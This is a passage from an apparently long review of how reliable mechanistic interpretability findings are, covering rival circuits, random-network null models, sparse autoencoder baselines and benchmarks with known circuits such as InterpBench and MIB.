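Three of the four circuits pass ablation, the test behind most faithfulness scores. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied and discards the correct answer, which includes both. Forcing a node to 1 while the input is 0 shows which circuit is correct, because the circuit without that node wrongly predicts an output of 0. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways.

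### Dissimilar circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They required each circuit to do its task with all edges outside it set to zero, and they call such a circuit a sheaf. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

One circuit found for the IOI task had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other benchmark tasks, the two circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. In 20 searches on the IOI task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. The penalty explains little of this low overlap, since only 20 edges appeared in every circuit from 20 searches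 without it.

Chen and colleagues attribute these results to the number of possible subsets. The model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its edges, and with so many edges, many different subsets add up to nearly the same total. Small differences between the totals don't matter as long as the right name still scores highest.

An edge would almost never appear in all 20 circuits by chance, but 11 edges did, and these alone were enough to get the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Chen and colleagues deny that these three are an essential core, because removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. They also found good circuits that used none of the three when they split the prompts by the order of the names. But removing any two cut the full model's accuracy to about 31%, and searches on the combined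 prompts found no good circuit without the three. The evidence against a single complete circuit is therefore stronger than the evidence against a small common core.

The three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With its query and key inputs cut, the head cannot direct its attention, so it may suppress "John" more because that name occurs twice. If so, the chain reaches the right answer by a different method from the three steps Wang and colleagues proposed.

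Fewer competing circuits qualify when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues, using a different search method, first required only that a circuit choose the right name, and the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

A precise enough question can even have a single answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their outputs on a prompt that had a different answer, and recorded how often the model switched to that answer. They looked for the smallest set that caused the switch more than 90% of the time. In each of five models that shared GPT-2 small's design and differed from one another only in the random seed used in training, exactly one pair of heads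 passed. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. These answers depend on the threshold, and at 95% some of the five models also needed three.

Redundancy also appears among individual neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how three small language models answer two-step questions. For each question, he selected 12 neurons to patch and tested all 4,096 subsets. One patch, for instance, was meant to shift the answer to a *Lion King* riddle from Scar to Simba. Among the questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

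### Many circuits, possibly one mechanism

Two circuits can differ without being rival explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a part with no effect on the output always produces a new, equally faithful circuit. Counting such circuits separately would make R look lower than it is.

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether the differences between real circuits matter. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control group. They ran three searches for each group in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

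In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search on a new sample of words. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, and circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that each band has its own circuit.

Several tests then suggested that the circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found for only one band and added them to the edges common to all the circuits. The added edges helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. To check the tests, the team trained small transformers on a task whose two rules did use different components, and the tests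 detected the difference.

The best interpretation is that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. The circuits also had their most important parts in common. All the groups shared 85% to 100% of the familiar copying route, in which a head that attends to the previous token feeds an induction head.

This only partly answers Chen and colleagues, and Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and did not try to make the circuits differ, so their circuits overlapped far more than the pair with 4.1% overlap. Nobody has shown that the two circuits in that pair use the same mechanism. Equal accuracy would not show it, because two circuits with the same score can fail on different prompts.

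### Realists, pragmatists and explanatory virtues

How much these rivals lower R depends on what one thinks an explanation is for. Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm, so at most one of several incompatible explanations can be true. They therefore need identifiability more than anyone else, because without it they may have found the right algorithm but have no evidence favouring it over its rivals.

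Pragmatists want a summary that helps people predict or control the network, so they can accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. R can then be high even when many explanations survive. But a pragmatic claim holds only for its stated use. For example, the IOI circuit predicts the model's choices well on the original prompts but not on prompts that repeat both names.

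Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose among the surviving explanations by their explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. Their list is meant for cases in which two teams explain the same behaviour in incompatible ways. It includes accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and the ability to explain many observations together. Another virtue is being "hard to vary", which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its fit by more than the complexity the change adds. Choosing by these virtues replaces equal prior odds (R) with unequal ones.

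This approach is reasonable, but its effect on R is hard to quantify. Simplicity can mean fewer parts, a shorter description or a shorter program, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that these may rank explanations differently. They argue from the philosophy of science that virtues indicate truth, but they don't count how often simpler explanations of networks turned out to be right. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation. In the network with nodes A and B, it favoured two wrong ones until the interventions ruled them out. It is therefore safer to use virtues to break ties after thorough testing than to decide what to test.

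The 12 matches in the second XOR network illustrate why the number of competing explanations matters. The table assumes that a researcher picks one of the surviving explanations at random and that this explanation then passes a further test with a Bayes factor of 16.

| Approach | Explanations left | True | R before the further test | PPV after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist, counting every match | 12 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
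| Realist, merging relabelled matches | 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Simplest formula only, after merging | 2 | At most 1 | At most 1 | At most 0.94 |
| Pragmatist who wants to predict interventions | 12 | 12 | No false rivals | 1.00 |

The third row is the most fragile because the simplest formula needs one neuron to detect that at least one input is on, and two different neurons fit that role. If the network uses both, as in the example with nodes A and B, neither match fully explains the behaviour.

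Rivals lower R only for claims that exclude one another. Many heads can matter to a behaviour at once, and several sets of heads can each be enough to produce it, so such claims can have high prior odds even in a very redundant network. Rivals lower R more for claims about the one algorithm or the smallest circuit. Work by He and colleagues gives an idea of how many more interventions it can take to rule out smaller circuits than to show that a set of heads is enough. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. They needed between 100,000 and 300,000 to show that no pair of heads was enough in a given model.

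## False alarms: explanations found in random networks

Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate α by running their whole method on a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for. Any claim to have found the mechanism there is false, so it counts as a false alarm. The usual null model for a neural network has the same architecture but random weights, because training cannot have put a mechanism into it.

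### A dead salmon and a random language model

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used a dead salmon as what is now the best-known null model. They put it in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the scanned volume, for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about eight should pass by chance. Sixteen did, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds.

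Imaging software normally included such corrections, but researchers did not always use them. In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 (71%) of 490 brain-imaging studies published in five journals in 2008 had used a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model from Google. The team randomised all of its weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations in each layer. They then tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. The team also trained a probe on each layer, and these probes predicted the sentiment better than chance.

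A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which are weak and come from a large number of tests, as in the salmon study. It would not remove the probe's success, because the probe also worked on sentences left out of its training. A random network still gives every word its own consistent vector, so the average over a review preserves some trace of the words in it. The probe can learn which traces go with praise, and so read sentiment from the activations even though the network does not compute it.

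The paper separates four kinds of failure that researchers often lump together as "fragility".

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Statistical corrections and error bars |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | Reporting how much error remains |
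| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More interventions or fewer candidate explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Null models, in many cases |

The correlations in random BERT are an example of estimation error, and the probe is an example of mismatch. Testing on random networks is a good way to expose both, but it helps less with non-identifiability, because two rival explanations may both fit the trained network and fail on random ones.

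### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then create B random networks, apply the same method to each, and count how many score at least as high. If k of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

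If two of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. If the trained network is no different from the random ones, p will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Researchers can therefore choose α, as medical researchers do, but only for the kinds of false claims that random networks represent.

The test takes fairly little compute. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. A researcher who tests many layers needs more. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a simple correction would divide the threshold by 12 and require at least 239 random networks.

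The team tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the commonest answer.
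- **Locations of places.** The probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160M. Here the team kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while trained layers raised it slightly, a significant difference.

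The sentiment result shows that above-chance probe accuracy is very weak evidence for a claim about what training produced. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and a probe on averaged activations may be too crude to detect what BERT learned. A stricter test lowers α but can also lower the detection rate.

The place-name result depends on the choice of null model. If the null model is guessing, even the embeddings seem to contain a map of the world. The team also kept the embeddings and randomised only the layers, which showed that the trained layers add a modest amount. Other null models include partly trained networks and shuffled labels, and each tests a different alternative explanation.

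### Saliency maps and control tasks

Researchers have argued about the right null model since they first used random weights to check saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Two simpler methods passed the check because their maps did change. In maps from other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map.

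In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produces similar pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain these failures. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network should highlight that object, but a map of a random network may highlight it too. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the sanity check.

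Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a useful method must depend on the network, but argued that a null model is informative only on inputs where the answer should change depending on whether the mechanism is present. They also worried that the check, done properly, might be too easy to pass, because it no longer distinguished between the two methods they compared.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes by randomising the labels instead of the network. In the real task, a probe predicts each word's part of speech. In the control task, it predicts a random tag that each word in the vocabulary keeps in every sentence. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

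They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have reached a high score on almost any labels. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

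Control tasks also have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations record which word is present, and a probe needs only that to look up the word's tag.

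*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the team trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, which a comparison with chance could not have shown.

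### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs usually produce thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers rely on automated scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether those scores would be lower if the underlying model had learned nothing.

They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so no token had a consistent vector.

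The study sampled 100 dictionary entries from each SAE. A language model read passages that activated an entry and described what the entry responds to. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the entry. The AUROC scores for these judgments separated trained from random versions least well in the largest model tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters. In that model, the trained and random scores overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers.

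Most of the descriptions may well have been accurate. Entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and a description that lists those tokens is correct. The description becomes a false alarm if someone concludes from it that the network learned the concept during training. A random network can therefore help estimate α for the claim "the model learned this feature", but not for the claim "this entry responds to these words".

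Random networks can pass this test because they preserve structure in their input. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few features out of many, or x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same few features pointing in new directions, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues' small simulations suggest that random layers may also make activations look sparser, but do not show which effect matters more in transformers.

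Heap and colleagues accept much of the objection that the SAEs worked correctly by describing the simple computation that a random network performs, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. In trained models, but not in random ones, they found that each entry's activity was spread more widely over different tokens in deeper layers. They also cite work on chess transformers, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful ideas in chess may be less visible in the raw input than words are in text, so a random network would have less to pass on.

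### Synthetic data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also examined the scores, starting with artificial data in which they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, which SAE users don't know in practice.

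SAEs are usually judged by explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the SAE reproduces. Korznikov and colleagues compared this measure with how closely the SAE's entries matched the true features. For each feature, they took the highest cosine similarity with any entry, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of entries active for every data point, while the others let the number vary. The team suggests that this variation left more room for alternative solutions.

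In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but that figure alone didn't show how many features each had recovered. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Because the dictionary had as many entries as there were features, most entries in those three SAEs must have either matched no true feature or duplicated another entry.

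The features in these experiments occurred independently of one another, which is unlikely in a language model. The team also tried a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the average best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. High explained variance is thus a poor guide to recovery in both settings, but the exact percentages may not apply to real models. TopK's advantage did not appear in the real-model tests described next.

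### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, used a null model. They kept a trained transformer, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomised part of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the transformer.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides which entries are active for a given activation, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each entry contributes to the reconstruction. The team built three baselines:

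- **Frozen decoder.** Every entry has a random direction that never changes. The encoder can still learn when to use it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each entry responds to. Training can adjust only the threshold for activation and the direction in the decoder.

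If standard scores measured whether an SAE had learned real features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. The team compared them on explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. For interpretability, a language model described each of 200 entries and predicted which of 100 passages would activate it. For probing, the team measured how well the best single entry identified a concept such as a person's profession. For editing, they replaced some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French.

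The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 entries active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

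Korznikov and colleagues summarise their baselines as scoring 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The frozen decoder also used some information from the data, because the team drew its random directions to resemble the overall spread of real activations.

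"Match" also overstates how well the baselines did as a group. Across two SAE designs and three layers in two language models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, an SAE with a major part left random can come close to a trained one on the scores that researchers use as evidence of real features.

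The scores look closer than they are because the interpretability, probing and editing scores don't start from zero. Guessing gives 0.5 on interpretability and probing, so on interpretability the trained SAE is 0.40 above chance and the baseline about 0.37. The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should also get about 0.5. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, the editing test barely distinguished the fully trained SAE from a baseline that had collapsed completely, with zero explained variance and chance-level probing. The trained SAE scored 0.527 and the collapsed baseline 0.485.

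The soft-frozen decoder is the best-performing baseline but also the most open to objection, because its training makes it more a restricted version of the method than a null model. Its encoder trains freely, and its decoder entries can change direction within a limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the entries have practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but an entry that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations usually have a similarity of around 0.02.

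The team chose it because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay near their random starting points early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves far less room to learn, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Learning within the limit accounts for some of the baseline's success, but probably not most of it.

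The frozen encoder and frozen decoder avoid this objection, but they also work on activations from a trained model. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck. The probing test picks the best entry for each concept, so it has a form of the multiple-comparisons problem in the salmon study.

### From average scores to a false-alarm rate

The closeness of the two average scores, 0.87 and 0.90, does not show that nearly all false features pass, because baselines with the same average can have different pass rates. Suppose that one baseline gives every entry a score of 0.7, while another gives half of them 0.5 and half 0.9. Both average 0.7, but if the pass mark is 0.8, α is zero for the first baseline and 50% for the second.

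The closest figure to a pass rate in these experiments comes from the frozen-encoder baseline, where roughly 30% of sampled features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. If researchers accepted every feature above 0.7, and if all of this baseline's features counted as false, α would be about 0.30. With the prior odds of 0.25 and detection rate of 0.8 from the worked example, the PPV would be 40%. Both conditions are doubtful, because there is no agreed pass mark and a feature with a random encoder may still respond to a real pattern in the text.

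A usable estimate would need somewhat different data from what these papers report:

1. A precise claim, such as "training produced this feature", and a null model in which that claim is certainly false.
2. A pass mark fixed before anyone sees the scores.
3. The score of every entry tested, from several independently randomised networks or SAEs, so that one can count how many pass.
4. The same selection that researchers apply before publishing. Papers tend to feature the most striking examples, whereas Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues sampled entries at random.

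The third step does not require a huge number of entries. If 60 of 200 independent entries pass, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 24% to 36%. If none pass, α is probably below 1.5%. But entries from the same SAE are not fully independent, so 200 entries from one training run give a less precise estimate.

False alarms can be counted for other methods too. Causal abstraction, which matches a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm, can produce explanations for random networks. Random circuits of the same size can serve as a null model for a proposed circuit. Each estimate covers only the kind of false explanation that its null model includes. Random networks leave out near misses, such as an explanation that identifies the right attention heads but the wrong algorithm. Measuring how often near misses pass requires a network whose mechanism is already known and a set of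 plausible but wrong explanations of it.

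## Detection rates: tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Tests on random networks measure how often a method finds something that isn't there. To measure the detection rate, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model. Researchers therefore build networks with known mechanisms.

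### From a program to a scored network

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP operations that act on each position separately become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Four steps lead from this program to a score for an interpretability method:

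1. **Compile the program.** Tracr traces the program into a graph with two operations. One marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and the other averages the marks so far. Tracr works out which values each operation can produce, translates them into an MLP and an attention head, and assigns these to layers. It then reserves separate dimensions of the activations for each variable and writes out the weights. The activations have 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction.
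2. **Train a more natural network to do the same.** Most weights in a compiled network are zero, which never happens in ordinary training. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train a new network with spare attention heads. They assign each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one, patch both parts in the same way, and train the new network until the outputs agree. For example, if they replace the marks for "x a c x" with those for "a a x x", both networks should output 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2.
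3. **Keep the spare parts out of the computation.** During training, they also patch the spare parts and penalise any change in the output. When they skipped this step, spare parts affected the output, so the answer key was wrong.
4. **Run a method and compare.** The key for this network lists four edges. A method called EAP-IG found three of them and added no others, according to Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*.

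InterpBench contains 86 such networks: 85 come from compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The keys record which parts carry out the computation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels for what each part does, covering 163 components in 84 circuits. With these labels, researchers can test for the near misses that random networks leave out.

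Researchers can also plant a behaviour, for instance by training a language model to respond oddly to a trigger phrase. The model is then much more like an ordinary one, but the researchers know only what it does, not which components are responsible. They can therefore test whether a method detects the behaviour, but not whether it finds the right components.

### Precision and recall

With a key, one can sort a method's output into true edges found (TP), false edges added (FP) and true edges missed (FN). Two ratios summarise the result:

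precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Each edge that a method returns amounts to a small mechanistic claim that the edge belongs to the circuit. Precision is the share of these claims that are true, so it is the PPV for individual edges. Recall is the detection rate for individual edges.

For the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, EAP-IG had a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4. It did much worse on a network that extracts the unique tokens from a string. That circuit has eight edges. EAP-IG found two of them and added five false ones, so its precision was 2/7 (0.29) and its recall was 2/8 (0.25).

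### What the methods miss and what they add

Yin and colleagues compared three methods on InterpBench's 16 main networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the original and the patched input. CircuitLasso, their own method, predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using as few connections as possible and making no interventions.

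The table pools their results for all 16 networks, which have 53 true edges between them. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Method | True edges found | True edges missed | False edges added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 17.3 | 35.7 | 13.7 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| EAP-IG | 26.7 | 26.3 | 8.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| CircuitLasso | 22.7 | 30.3 | 7.0 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Yin and colleagues average over networks instead and report precisions of 0.51, 0.85 and 0.71. They count a network's precision as zero when a method returns no edges, which happened three times each for EAP and CircuitLasso. Recall is similar either way.

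EAP, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso all miss more true edges than they add false ones. EAP is the worst on both measures. CircuitLasso adds slightly fewer false edges than EAP-IG but misses more true ones. None recovered the complete circuit of any network.

Nine of the networks have just two true edges, and in all nine EAP-IG found one and missed the other, which is unlikely to be chance. The method may be unable to detect some type of edge, or the answer key may include an edge that the method never returns. If so, a recall of 0.50 is weak evidence of how often EAP-IG would detect other kinds of edge.

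In another network, which labels a series of numbers as rising, falling or constant, each of the three methods returned two edges, both false. All three missed the same three true edges, even though CircuitLasso works quite differently from the other two. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

This comparison omits ACDC, an older method that works backwards from the output, patching edges one at a time and dropping those with little effect. Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG on the same 16 networks (p = 0.10), and plain EAP was the worst of the five methods they tested.

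### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used comparison of circuit methods. It tests methods on four ordinary language models and on one built network, which has six layers of four heads and follows a simplified IOI circuit. The correct circuit is known only for the built network, so for that network *MIB* reports AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one. For the ordinary models, it reports how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, where zero is a perfect match.

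| Method | AUROC on the built network (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, three kinds of ablation | 0.73–0.78 | 0.03–0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns what to prune | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge individually | 0.28 | 0.02 |

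Patching every edge individually came closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour but ranked the built network's edges worse than random scores did. This is surprising, because EAP is only a fast approximation of that method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss what several do together. The AUROC figures come from a single network, and the random scores averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.50, so small differences between methods mean little.

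Newer results on MIB don't improve the estimate of detection rates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods. Some beat the earlier ones on ordinary models, but none has a score on the built network. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared a new method, JuntaLearner, with the one introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). Across twelve pairs of models and tasks, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of 12 for faithfulness, meaning closeness to the full model, and the other method scored 1.0. The gap is large, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found on InterpBench tasks that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness.

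Some researchers use the IOI circuit, which was found by hand in GPT-2 small, as a stand-in for a known mechanism. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), EAP and its variants recovered 60% to 67% of the circuit's attention heads, while CD-T recovered none. However, 12 of the 15 components CD-T selected were MLPs, which the original IOI study did not try to explain. Its score of zero therefore measures disagreement with an earlier claim and may not be an error.

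### When the correct circuit fails the test

Even when a search finds the correct circuit, that circuit can fail the ablation test that usually follows. Gupta and colleagues ran this test on the true circuits of the 16 main networks, replacing all other parts with their average activations. Accuracy stayed above 80% in 11 networks and above 90% in seven. With zeros instead of averages, accuracy stayed above 80% in only eight.

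If researchers required 80% accuracy, this test's detection rate would be 11/16 (0.69) with averages and 8/16 (0.50) with zeros. These are rough figures from a few very small networks, and the 80% pass mark is only an illustration, but they suggest that the detection rate of 0.8 in the worked example may be too high.

The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens had the lowest score. With averages, none of its outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% were within 0.25, but that is a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1.

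Replacing many activations at once may push a network into states that never occur in normal use, where even the right circuit stops working. The answer key could also be incomplete. While training the 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues patched the spare parts (those outside the intended circuit) only one at a time, so one spare part could have learned to back up another, like the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small. For later networks, they patched random groups of spare parts together to discourage this.

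### Low detection and negative findings

A low detection rate reduces PPV even when false alarms are rare. Suppose a network has 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, and a method accepts 1% of the false ones, or 10 edges. If it detects 80% of the true edges, it returns 8 true and 10 false edges, for a PPV of 0.44. If it detects only 30%, it returns 3 true and 10 false edges, and PPV falls to 0.23.

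Missed parts do more damage to negative findings, such as "no such mechanism was found". After a negative result, the odds that the mechanism exists are

posterior odds = prior odds × β / (1 − α)

The table assumes that a researcher initially considers the mechanism as likely as not, and that the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Detection rate | Probability that the mechanism exists after a negative result |
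|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 34% |
| 0.33 | 41% |

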